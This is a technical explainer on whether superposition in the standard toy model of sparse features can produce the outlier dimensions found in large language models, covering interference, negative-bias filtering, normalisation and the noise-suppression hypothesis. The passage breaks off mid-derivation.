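# Does superposition alone produce outlier dimensions in toy models?

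## What are superposition, interference and outlier dimensions?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more properties of its input than its hidden layer has dimensions. Researchers study it mainly in toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data so that the experimenter knows every property in advance. Outlier dimensions are found in large language models, where a handful of the thousands of coordinates in the hidden state hold values many times larger than the others. Superposition creates noise, and one hypothesis is that outlier dimensions may help the network suppress it. If so, a toy model with more properties to store than dimensions might also develop an outlier dimension.

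### Features, directions and interference

A network turns its input into a list of numbers at each layer. The list at a layer between input and output is called a hidden state, written h. If h has m entries, it is a point in an m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in that space, such as a curve at some spot in an image or a mention of a famous person in a text. It is hard to say what should count as a feature in a real network, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses three definitions without committing to any. In a toy model, the features are the n numbers x_1, …, x_n that the experimenter feeds in, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

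In a linear representation each feature has a direction, a vector W_i of m numbers, and the hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so allowing a small overlap makes room for many more features.

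The overlap has a price. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of h with the feature's direction (multiply entry by entry, then add). Suppose W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and an input contains feature 2 at strength 1 but not feature 1. Then h = (0.6, 0.8). The readout of feature 2 is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which is right. The readout of feature 1 is 0.6, although feature 1 is absent. That stray 0.6 is interference. For any number of features the readout splits into two parts:

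W_i·h = |W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from every other active feature.

At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so among any three, at least two must overlap, meaning their inner product is not zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the general limit. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least n(n − m)/m. Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another meet this bound, which is 1.5. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so the six ordered pairs contribute 1/4 each.

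A better arrangement can make the interference harmless, although it cannot lower that total. In the 120° arrangement, if only one feature is active, the other two readouts are negative. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it removes the interference and the input is recovered perfectly, even though three features share two dimensions. If all three features are active at equal strength, however, their directions cancel and h = 0, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

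The benefit of superposition depends on how rarely features fire together. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input, so a feature fires with probability p = 1 − S. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension in opposite directions, so that h = x_1 − x_2. The features are read back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both fire, which happens with probability p². They then cancel and are both read as zero, so the expected squared error is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and always reporting zero for the other has an expected squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse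 the features are.

### The standard toy model

The network that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition has become the standard toy model of the subject. It squeezes n features into m hidden dimensions and tries to get them back:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the vector of feature values, and W is an m-by-n matrix whose columns are the directions W_i. Multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ takes the inner product of h with each direction. The bias b adds a learned constant to each of the n outputs, and x' is the reconstruction. Because the same matrix encodes and decodes, it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. The hidden layer has no bias, activation function or normalisation of its own.

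The data are synthetic. Each x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. In principle every feature can have its own sparsity, but most of the experiments use one value of S for all. It follows from this distribution that a feature is never negative and that its average value is p/2. Training minimises a squared error in which some features count for more than others:

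L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. In a first experiment, Elhage and colleagues set n = 20, m = 5 and I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature was 30% less important than the one before it.

They compared this model with a linear one that lacks the ReLU. The linear model kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen, much as principal component analysis would. With dense features (S = 0), the ReLU model did the same. As sparsity rose, it began to store extra features in opposite pairs like the one above, starting with less important ones. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. Superposition therefore requires sparse features as well as n larger than m. Together, these two conditions create superposition pressure, the incentive to overlap features.

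For a feature without a direction, the bias in these models supplies the feature's average value as a best guess. In crowded, sparse models, the bias turns negative, which helps filter out interference.

### The residual stream and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have machinery that the toy model lacks. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a hidden state for each one. Every layer reads this state, computes something from it and adds the result back:

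H_{l+1} = H_l + F_l(H_l)

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Because layers can only add to this sum, a large value that an early layer writes into one coordinate stays there until a later layer cancels it.

Elhage and colleagues list the residual stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes individual coordinates special. One could multiply the coordinates by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights applied to them, and have the same model. A layer that applies a ReLU to each coordinate separately has a privileged basis, because the same multiplication would change its result. On this view, there is no obvious reason for very large values in the residual stream to line up with particular coordinates.

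In the common design, each layer normalises the stream before reading it, that is, divides it by a measure of its own size. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that many current models use, RMSNorm. For a vector a with d entries it computes

a_i → g_i a_i / RMS(a), where RMS(a) = √((a_1² + … + a_d²)/d)

and g_i is a learned gain for each coordinate. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation, so the two agree when the mean is zero. Either way the divisor pools all the coordinates, and one enormous entry shrinks all the others.

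### Outlier dimensions in large models

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) describe outlier dimensions they found while trying to run language models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Simple rounding schemes worked for small models but failed for larger ones. A rounding grid has to cover the largest value present, so when one value is huge, the grid's steps are so wide that the small values all round to zero.

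Dettmers and colleagues identified outlier dimensions by looking for values of magnitude 6 or more that recurred in the same hidden dimension, in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 such values for each sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. The values appeared in every layer and at about 75% of positions, and in almost every outlier dimension they all had the same sign. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 600 to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

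In a companion blog post, which he called more speculative than the paper, Dettmers put the size of the outliers at about 15 in a model with 6 billion parameters, 60 in one with 13 billion and 95 in OPT-66B, which has 66 billion. One typical outlier dimension had the values −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67 over successive tokens, while most ordinary entries were smaller than 1. Dettmers also suggested in the post that these dimensions help the network remove noisy or irrelevant features (the noise-suppression hypothesis).

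Outlier dimensions seem to emerge abruptly as parameter count grows, with the share of affected layers jumping from 65% at 6 billion parameters to 100% at 6.7 billion. The rise is smooth when plotted against perplexity, and even the smallest model in the study, with 125 million parameters, had one outlier dimension. Large size is therefore not an obvious precondition, so it is reasonable to look for outlier dimensions in small networks, though a 125-million-parameter model is still much larger than a toy model.

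These figures come from models from 2022 and earlier, but more recent open models still show the pattern. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found fixed dimensions with large values on most tokens in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.

*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) examines such a dimension, the one dominant channel (hidden coordinate) in a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. Deleting the channel at the input to the attention layers raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, but replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model evidently depends on the channel's overall level and hardly at all on how it varies from token to token. The channel therefore works much like a constant direction, one in which the hidden state has nearly the same value on every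 input.

### Massive activations

Language models also have massive activations, which are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a single entry of a hidden state whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of that state. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four at a time among about 40,000 entries. These appeared in two dimensions, and only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest was above 2,000, while the median was 0.2.

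An outlier dimension is large on most tokens, whereas a massive activation is a very large value on a few special tokens. Sun and colleagues checked whether the two coincide by applying Dettmers' thresholds to the same models. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

The same dimension can show both phenomena. In Qwen3-235B, Qiu and colleagues observed that dimension 1423 has a massive activation on the first token and is also persistently large on most others. But one phenomenon can exist without the other. Qwen3-Next has a gate in its attention layers that removes the need for massive activations, and its largest residual value is only 38.5, yet its dimension 1572 stays larger than all the rest across tokens. Qiu and colleagues give GPT-OSS as another example, but it is less certain. *Measuring Maximum Activations in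 Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version, which passes the test for a massive activation, as did 20 of the 24 recent models in the paper's main comparison.

The two phenomena are alike in that both behave like constants. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero cut its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while fixing them at their mean values left it at 68.94%.

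### The question for toy models

The standard toy model has no sequence of tokens and maps each input vector x to one hidden state h. The natural counterpart of an outlier dimension is therefore a coordinate of h whose values are far larger than the other coordinates' values on most inputs. A coordinate that spiked on only a few rare inputs would instead resemble a massive activation, and would not bear on the noise-suppression hypothesis in the same way.

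Here, superposition "alone" means that the standard toy model with sparse features has more features (n) than hidden dimensions (m) and is otherwise unchanged: it keeps its output bias, has no normalisation in the hidden layer, uses the same optimiser, and all its features fire equally often. If a very large coordinate appears under those conditions, having more features than dimensions is enough to cause it. If one appears only after someone removes the bias, adds normalisation, switches the optimiser or makes some features much more frequent than others, superposition is at most part of the explanation and may play no part.

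## Why might storing too many features call for a very large dimension?

The noise-suppression hypothesis comes from the blog post that accompanied *LLM.int8()*. In it, Dettmers proposes that a transformer has one stream of processing that learns features that explain the input and another that learns features that remove other features. For example, a network that tells dogs from cats does better if it sharpens the features that separate them, such as eyes and ears, and discards those they share, such as fur colour. The more irrelevant features the early layers remove, the fewer conflicting features the later layers must handle.

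Any layer may need to remove features, so it helps if all layers can use the same hidden dimensions to do it. On this account, the network reserves a few dimensions for this and keeps a very large value of known sign in each. A layer can then silence a feature with just a weight of the right sign on one of those dimensions. Dettmers reports that about 60% of layers use the same outlier dimension in models with 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and that all layers do at about 6.7 billion.

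### A worked example with four tokens

Dettmers illustrates the mechanism with four tokens, each with a hidden state of four entries, the third of which is the outlier dimension. The next layer turns each hidden state into four outputs, each a weighted sum of the entries, and the aim is to remove the first and fourth outputs. All the weights are −1 except the two that connect the outlier dimension to those outputs, which are +1.

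For the first token, the hidden state is (0, 1, −60, 4). The ordinary entries 0, 1 and 4 add −5 to every output. The outlier adds −60 to the first and fourth outputs and +60 to the other two, so the result is (−65, 55, 55, −65). The same sums for all four tokens are:

| Token | Hidden state | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1, −60, 4) | (−65, 55, 55, −65) |
| Second | (3, 0, −50, −2) | (−51, 49, 49, −51) |
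| Third | (−1, 0, −55, 1) | (−55, 55, 55, −55) |
| Fourth | (3, 2, −60, 1) | (−66, 54, 54, −66) |

A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the largest numbers. Here the shares round to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for every token. A ReLU would also set the first and fourth outputs to zero every time.

So a single weight can switch off an output whatever the ordinary entries are. But the ordinary entries have no influence on the result, and the same two outputs disappear for every token, whatever the context, because the weights fix the choice. If the outlier dimension were zero, adding a constant bias of (−56, 56, 56, −56) to the layer's outputs would give the same shares.

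The two-stream account comes from the post, where Dettmers warns that many of the findings were left out of the paper because they were too hard to verify robustly, and asks readers to treat them with caution. The measurements by Dettmers and colleagues are compatible with the account. An outlier dimension nearly always keeps one sign, which the mechanism requires. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero also cut the average top attention probability from about 40% to about 20%, so the model spread its attention more widely. This shows that the dimensions affect attention, but they could do so without removing any noise.

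### Interference as one kind of noise

Dettmers's post doesn't mention superposition. The noise he describes consists of features that are irrelevant in context and the many weak features that natural language activates. Fur colour is an example, and it would be noise even if every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A network may therefore have a lot of noise to suppress without any superposition, and superposition matters to the hypothesis only because it adds interference.

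There are good theoretical reasons to expect networks to suppress interference. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study networks that compute with overlapping features as well as storing them. They construct a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair among m features (m here counts features, not dimensions), using a number of neurons that grows only roughly as m^(2/3). To chain such computations through a deep network, they add "error correction" layers. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim calls the same thing noise suppression and argues that interference would otherwise grow out of control.

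Experiments give some support to the idea that language models correct interference between features. Heimersheim rotated real GPT-2 hidden states in random directions and found that the model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Artificial hidden states drawn at random had no such plateau. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* reports a sharper test. A network that corrects interference should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push spread over two. The test measures this preference with an exponent, which is 2 if only the overall size of the push matters. The exponent averaged 2.42 for directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, and 2.03 for random directions. The result for concept directions held in six language models.

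None of this suggests an outlier dimension. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* traces the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Holding the output of those blocks fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention output fixed had little effect. Noise suppression may need only ordinary nonlinear units. A very large dimension would be involved only if its large value did something useful, and there are at least three candidates for what that could be.

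### The threshold version

In a sparse model, interference is often weaker than the signal of a feature that is present. A unit can remove the weak values and keep the strong ones by subtracting a cutoff θ that lies between the two and applying a ReLU. The cutoff can come from a bias of −θ, or from a hidden coordinate with a constant value c that feeds into the unit with weight −θ/c.

It is easier to explain why superposition would call for a cutoff than why the cutoff would call for a very large value, because the cutoff depends only on the product of a coordinate's value and its weight. A coordinate at 1,000 with a weight of −0.0003 gives a cutoff of 0.3, but so does a coordinate at 1 with a weight of −0.3.

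One possible reason for a large value is economy, which a short derivation can illustrate. Suppose training penalises the square of every weight, one weight of size c writes the constant, and K units each read it with a weight of size θ/c. The total penalty is

c² + Kθ²/c²

and it is smallest when c = K^(1/4)·√θ. For θ = 1 and 10,000 readers, c is 10 and each reading weight is 0.1. A shared constant could therefore grow fairly large under these assumptions, but what drives it is the number of readers. Overlap between features enters only through θ.

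The threshold version also requires the outlier dimension's value to be steady, but the typical outlier dimension in the blog post ranged from −20 to −67 over six tokens. With a weight of 0.006, the cutoff is 0.3 when the value is −50, 0.12 at −20 and 0.40 at −67. Interference of 0.2 would therefore get through at −20 but not at −50 or −67. Normalisation doesn't fix this, because it divides the signal and the cutoff by the same number. The dominant channel in the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer is a better candidate, since replacing it with its average did little harm.

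Work on massive activations comes closest to showing that a transformer will build its own bias out of a large value. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with explicit key and value biases in their attention layers no longer developed massive activations. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, conclude that the outliers had served as scaling factors rather than as a missing bias. They trained five versions of GPT-2 with different attention formulas. Outliers still developed when they added a fixed bias or one that varied with context. The outliers disappeared only in the two versions whose formula could scale the attention output up or down according to context, one of which was the version with key and value biases. These outliers are massive activations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to outlier dimensions, but it does show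 that behaving like a constant is weak evidence of serving as a bias.

### The rescaling version

A large value in one dimension can also shrink the others through normalisation. Suppose 99 of a hidden state's 100 entries have magnitude 1. If the last entry is also 1, the root mean square is 1 and normalisation changes nothing. If the last entry is 100, the root mean square is about 10, and normalisation shrinks the other 99 entries to about a tenth of their size.

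This doesn't separate signal from noise, because both shrink by the same factor. It needs help from a later nonlinearity with a fixed cutoff. For any divisor r,

ReLU(x/r − θ) = ReLU(x − rθ)/r

so dividing the input by r has the same effect as multiplying the cutoff by r, apart from the overall scale. With a cutoff of 0.2, for example, a signal of 1 and interference of 0.3 both get through. Halve them and the signal still passes at 0.5, but the interference is now 0.15 and the ReLU removes it. The rescaling version thus depends on a cutoff that already exists, and a network that can learn its cutoffs could simply raise them. A large value would be more useful here if it varied with the input, since the cutoff could then rise when there was more interference to remove.

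Qiu and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions rescale the other entries. The learned gain on an outlier dimension is often tiny, for example 0.006 when the average gain is about 1. The large value enlarges the divisor, and the gain then shrinks the value itself before it reaches the layer. That would be odd if the value's main purpose were to act as a switch. It could still supply a modest cutoff, because an entry in a state with 2,048 entries can be as large as about 45 after normalisation, and 0.006 times 45 is 0.27. Qiu and colleagues leave open why networks need the rescaling. Interference could be the reason, but they neither propose nor test this.

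There is some evidence that a trained model can suppress noise without rescaling. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* tested the GPT-2 Large from that study and found plateaus almost identical to those of the original model. But these models had LayerNorm throughout their original training and lost it during fine-tuning. Other parts of the model may have learned to do what LayerNorm did, and the result is little evidence about why outliers form during training.

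### The selective version

The matrix example belongs to a third version, in which later layers use the large value to switch off particular features completely. This value must be larger than a threshold, which lies below the signals worth keeping, because it has to outweigh any signal the unit could receive.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes the same arithmetic in sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that researchers train to split hidden states into features. Suppose one dimension stays near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large dimension adds 10 to a unit's input, so the unit always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so it never does.

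How many units this affects depends on γ, the size of the average hidden state divided by the size of the variation around it. For an untrained autoencoder with random weights, Simon and colleagues derive that a ReLU silences a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of the units on all of 100,000 inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is about one unit in 100,000 at γ = 1, and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value they measured in the protein model AlphaFold3. Silencing units this way is a defect in an autoencoder, but it shows that large dimensions in real networks are big enough to work as switches.

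The argument from superposition is weakest here. Which features suffer interference depends on which others are active, so a useful switch would have to change with the input. If the weights hold a switch permanently off, the unit loses that feature, which makes sense if the feature is irrelevant but not if the network is trying to store it. A dimension whose value varies from token to token could still act as a switch, since −20 is still far larger in magnitude than ordinary entries. But replacing the dominant channel with a constant does little harm, so that channel is evidently not switching features on and off according to context.

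Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that layers coordinate through one known dimension. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes a transformer trained so that every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through its own random rotation. No coordinate had the same meaning in two layers, yet the model performed essentially as well as an ordinary one. However, the layers could still have shared a direction with very large values that was not a coordinate. The experiments also used models of around 200 million parameters, far below the size at which Dettmers expects full coordination.

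### Sufficient, necessary or contributory

"Superposition causes outlier dimensions" can mean three things, and different findings would refute each.

If superposition alone is enough to produce outlier dimensions, the standard toy model should develop one when its features are sparse and outnumber its dimensions. A well-trained model whose features clearly overlap but which has no outlier dimension would refute this. The test has to cover a wide range of sparsity and of n/m, the ratio of features to dimensions, because the pressure to store features in superposition could be too low in any one setting.

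If superposition is necessary for outlier dimensions, a toy model with no more features than dimensions (n ≤ m) and perpendicular feature directions should have none. Whether outliers appear without superposition is hard to check in a language model, because nobody can count the features. But there is evidence that some outliers have a purpose unrelated to interference. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, by Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, traces outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models to a tendency to predict frequent words, which the other dimensions counterbalance when the context favors a different word.

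Superposition could also be only a contributing factor, with more superposition pressure making the outlier larger or more likely when some other condition holds, such as a missing bias or a normalised hidden layer. This can be true even if both stronger claims are false. It is false if outliers appear under those conditions but their size doesn't change with the pressure. Each feature averages p/2, so doubling n at a fixed firing probability p also doubles the average total input. That could enlarge the hidden state whether or not features overlap more. Halving p at the same time keeps the total constant.

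None of the three versions of the hypothesis gives much reason to expect that superposition alone would produce outlier dimensions. The standard toy model already has an output bias to supply a threshold, and it has no normaliser that a large value could enlarge and no later layers that could share a switch. If the model developed an outlier dimension anyway, noise suppression would be a poor explanation.

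## How do toy models filter interference with negative biases?

The standard toy model can use its output bias to suppress noise with a threshold. If the bias b_i is negative, the output for feature i stays at zero until the readout exceeds |b_i|.

### Inputs with one active feature

Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features that are active at once:

L = S^n L_0 + (1 − S) S^(n−1) L_1 + … + (1 − S)^n L_n

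Here L_k is the loss from all inputs with exactly k active features. When features are sparse enough, L_0 and L_1 dominate. For example, with five features that are each active 5% of the time, 77% of inputs have no active features, 20% have one and only 2% have more than one.

The empty inputs contribute L_0 = Σ_i ReLU(b_i)², which penalises positive biases and leaves negative ones free. With every importance set to 1, the one-active-feature loss is

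L_1 = Σ_i ∫ (x − ReLU(|W_i|² x + b_i))² dx + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} ∫ ReLU((W_i·W_j) x + b_j)² dx

where x runs from 0 to 1. The single sum measures how badly the model reproduces the active feature. The double sum measures false signals, meaning positive outputs for features that are absent.

Negative interference doesn't increase the loss as long as b_j is zero or less, because the ReLU turns it into zero. Features in opposite directions therefore need no bias.

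Positive interference does cause false signals, and a negative bias can remove them. Suppose two directions have an inner product c > 0 and the bias is −β, with β between 0 and c. The false-signal integral is then

(c − β)³/(3c)

and it vanishes once β reaches c. Because of the cube, even a partial bias does a lot: setting β to half of c removes seven eighths of the error.

The bias also weakens true signals, because the model subtracts the same β when the feature is present. If the feature's direction has length 1, a true signal of strength x comes out as x − β, or as zero if x is less than β.

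### Five features in two dimensions

The regular pentagon is the simplest arrangement in which the model needs a negative bias to filter interference. Its five directions lie in a plane, 72° apart, so each has two neighbours with cosine 0.309 and two more distant directions with cosine −0.809. The ReLU removes the negative interference from the distant pair, while the bias has to remove the positive interference from the neighbours.

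With unit vectors and no bias, an input of 1 on one feature produces the correct output of 1 and false signals of 0.309 on its two neighbours. A bias of −0.309 sets both false signals to zero but also cuts the active output to 0.691. To compensate, the model can lengthen its vectors. If every vector has squared length q, the false signals grow to 0.309q, so removing them takes a bias of −0.309q, and the active output for an input x becomes q(x − 0.309). With q = 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, an input of 1 again produces an output of 1.

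But lengthening doesn't restore inputs of every strength. An input of 0.5 now comes out as 0.276, and anything below 0.309 still comes out as zero. The best compromise lets some interference through. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution when one feature is active at a time, with a length of 1.170 (squared length 1.370) and a bias of −0.282.

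| Setting | Squared length | Bias | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 0.5 | False signal in each neighbour at x = 1 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| Neighbours silenced | 1 | −0.309 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.076 |
| Silenced and lengthened | 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Best compromise | 1.370 | −0.282 | 1.088 | 0.403 | 0.141 | 0.016 |

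The last column gives the error across all five outputs, calculated from L_1, when one feature is active with random strength. Silencing the neighbours without lengthening the vectors produces a larger error than using no filter. The bias and the vector length have to change together, which reduces the error to a quarter of its unfiltered value.

The filter also makes the fifth feature worth storing. A model could instead store four features in two opposite pairs and ignore the fifth, with an average error of 0.067. Without the filter, arranging all five as a pentagon of unit vectors barely reduces that error.

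Elhage and colleagues also explain the longer vectors as compensation for the bias. They give the relation as |W_i| = 1/(1 − b_i), but this would make the vectors shorter when the bias is negative. Recovering an input of 1 exactly requires |W_i|² = 1 − b_i.

The filter gets stronger as more features share the plane. Chen and colleagues' solution for six features has vectors of length 1.321 and a bias of −0.618, compared with length 1 and no bias for four. Crowding therefore makes the weights larger, but it lengthens all the vectors equally. The pentagon's vectors sum to zero, so the average hidden state is zero when each feature is equally likely to fire. Its mean square is also the same in every direction of the plane, q/6, or about 0.23 at the best compromise. No choice of the two coordinates therefore gives either one a nonzero average or a larger mean square than the other.

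### Many active features

A larger model may have dozens of features active at once even if each one is rare, and L_1 is then a poor guide. Each readout receives many small contributions, some positive and some negative, whose sum is roughly Gaussian. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use this to approximate the loss. They treat the interference in a readout, relative to the squared length of the vectors, as a Gaussian variable η with mean zero and variance

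σ² = k ⟨x²⟩ (n − m)/(m(n − 1))

where k is the number of active features and ⟨x²⟩ is the mean square strength of an active feature. That is 1/3 for strengths between 0 and 1, and 4/3 in their own experiments, where strengths run from 0 to 2. The remaining factor is the smallest possible average squared cosine between n directions in m dimensions. It is the lower limit n(n − m)/m on the total, divided among the n(n − 1) ordered pairs.

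With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and ten active at a time, the average squared cosine between features is 0.0009, so the interference has variance σ² = 0.003 and standard deviation σ = 0.055. This is small compared with the average signal strength of 0.5, but the errors add up over 9,990 inactive outputs. With unit vectors and no bias, about half of these outputs are positive, and their squared errors total about 15. A model that always outputs zero would do better, since its error would be the sum of the ten active features' squared strengths, which is only 3.3.

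With a bias of −0.164, or three standard deviations, only about 13 inactive outputs still exceed the threshold, and their total squared error is below 0.01. The bias also reduces each of the ten active outputs by up to 0.164. This brings the total squared error to nearly 0.3, almost all of it from shrinking the true signals. Longer vectors can recover part of this loss.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, express the trade as an average over whether a feature is off or on. With q for the squared length, the loss per feature is

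(1 − p) E[ReLU(qη + b)²] + p E[(x − ReLU(q(x + η) + b))²]

When p is small, the off term has by far the larger weight, so the model must suppress false signals before it can improve accuracy. Guo and colleagues find that, in the limit of many active features and much greater width, the best bias approaches −σ√(2 log(n/k̄)), where k̄ is the average number of active features and the logarithm is natural. In the example, this is 3.7 standard deviations below zero. With a hundred times as many features and the same k̄, the figure rises only to 4.8.

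The length also grows modestly. For strengths between 0 and 1, their formula gives a length of about 1 + 0.75|b|. This agrees well with a model that Cowsik and colleagues trained, which had a bias of −0.18 and a squared length of about 1.29. One length and one bias, shared by every feature, are therefore enough to describe the filter when all features are alike.

Minimising interference also works against an outlier dimension. The variance formula assumes that the average squared cosine is at its minimum, which unit vectors reach only if they cover the space evenly, so that Σ_i (W_i·e)² equals n/m for every unit vector e. If this sum were larger in one direction, the total overlap would be higher.

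Guo and colleagues found that when m is a sizeable fraction of n, training skews the interference so that large positive values are rarer than in a Gaussian distribution. Only positive values pass through the ReLU, so the Gaussian approximation overestimates the loss somewhat.

The toy model assumes that features are independent. Interference between features that tend to occur together can be useful, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows with a feature for the word "Christmas". The model reconstructs this feature at a strength of only 0.2 when it appears alone, but interference from related words improves the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contain the word. When the related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias prevents a false positive. The same bias weakens the reconstruction when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

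### What a bias can cancel

The pentagon and the Gaussian model both have interference that averages to about zero. If the average isn't zero, the bias can absorb it. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, make this explicit for features that are either 0 or 1. They choose

b_i = −½|W_i|² − p Σ_{j≠i} W_i·W_j

so that the readout plus the bias becomes

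|W_i|² (x_i − ½) + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)(x_j − p)

One part of the bias sets a threshold halfway between the values for an absent and a present feature, and the other subtracts the average interference, leaving only the fluctuation around that average. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread vectors, the filter identifies the active features with high probability as long as their expected number is well below m/log n.

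Guarantees for every possible input are much weaker. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a threshold of ½ is certain to work on unit vectors if the number of active features times the largest overlap is below ½. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use 50 vectors in 25 dimensions whose overlaps all have magnitude 1/7, so the guarantee covers any three active features. Their example has six active features, and a threshold of 6/7 still separates them from the rest because many of the overlaps cancel. They then multiply all 50 vectors by √(7/3) and the bias by 7/3 to bring the outputs back towards 1, the same correction as for the pentagon.

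A fixed bias can't adjust to the noise in each input, which increases with the number of active features, k (σ² is proportional to k). In the example with 10,000 features, a bias of −0.164 is 4.7 standard deviations when four features are active but only 2.4 when sixteen are. It therefore removes more signal than necessary when few features are active and lets more noise through when many are. Guo and colleagues find that the loss rises with the variance of k, at first roughly in proportion. A threshold that rose with k would therefore be useful, and a direction shared by all features looks like a natural way to provide one.

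### A direction shared by all features

Suppose every feature has the same component along one unit vector u:

W_i = a·u + v_i

with each v_i perpendicular to u. Write A = x_1 + … + x_n for the total activity of an input. The hidden state is then

h = aA·u + Σ_j x_j v_j

Since features are never negative, the component along u is never negative either, and it grows with the number of active features, so u could easily look like an outlier dimension. In the example with 10,000 features, A averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1.8. If a is 0.173, the component along u averages 0.87, which is 15 times the root mean square along an ordinary direction (about 0.058), even though this shared direction accounts for only 3% of each vector's squared length.

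The standard toy model uses the same vectors to read the features back, so the readout of feature i is

W_i·h = a²A + Σ_j (v_i·v_j) x_j

Every readout gains a²A, whether or not its feature is present. A more negative bias cancels the average of this term, which is a²np/2, or 0.15 in the example, but it doesn't remove the variation. The standard deviation of the term is 1.8 × 0.03, or 0.055, which is as large as the existing interference. This doubles the variance of the interference and roughly doubles the loss.

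The shared direction also has the opposite effect to a filter, because it adds most to the readouts when many features are active, which is when the threshold should be higher. Giving half the features a component of −a doesn't solve this, because features in each half then inhibit those in the other half but still excite those in their own.

Training should therefore drive a towards zero. Elhage and colleagues reach the same conclusion geometrically: if all features are equally important and equally sparse, the best input direction to leave out is (1, 1, 1, …), in which all features rise together. Leaving it out makes the vectors W_i sum to zero, so they have no shared component. If the vectors have unit length, their average pairwise cosine is then −1/(n − 1), the lowest possible value. Guo and colleagues' trained models with equal-length vectors reach this value.

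This argument holds only if total activity, A, varies across inputs. If A were the same on every input, the bias could cancel a²A completely. A shared direction would then have no benefit, and its only drawback would be the dimension it occupied.

Separate decoder weights change the sign. Let the encoder keep W_i = a·u + v_i, but let the decoder read feature i with v_i − g·u, where g is positive. The output becomes

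x'_i = ReLU(Σ_j (v_i·v_j) x_j − gaA + b_i)

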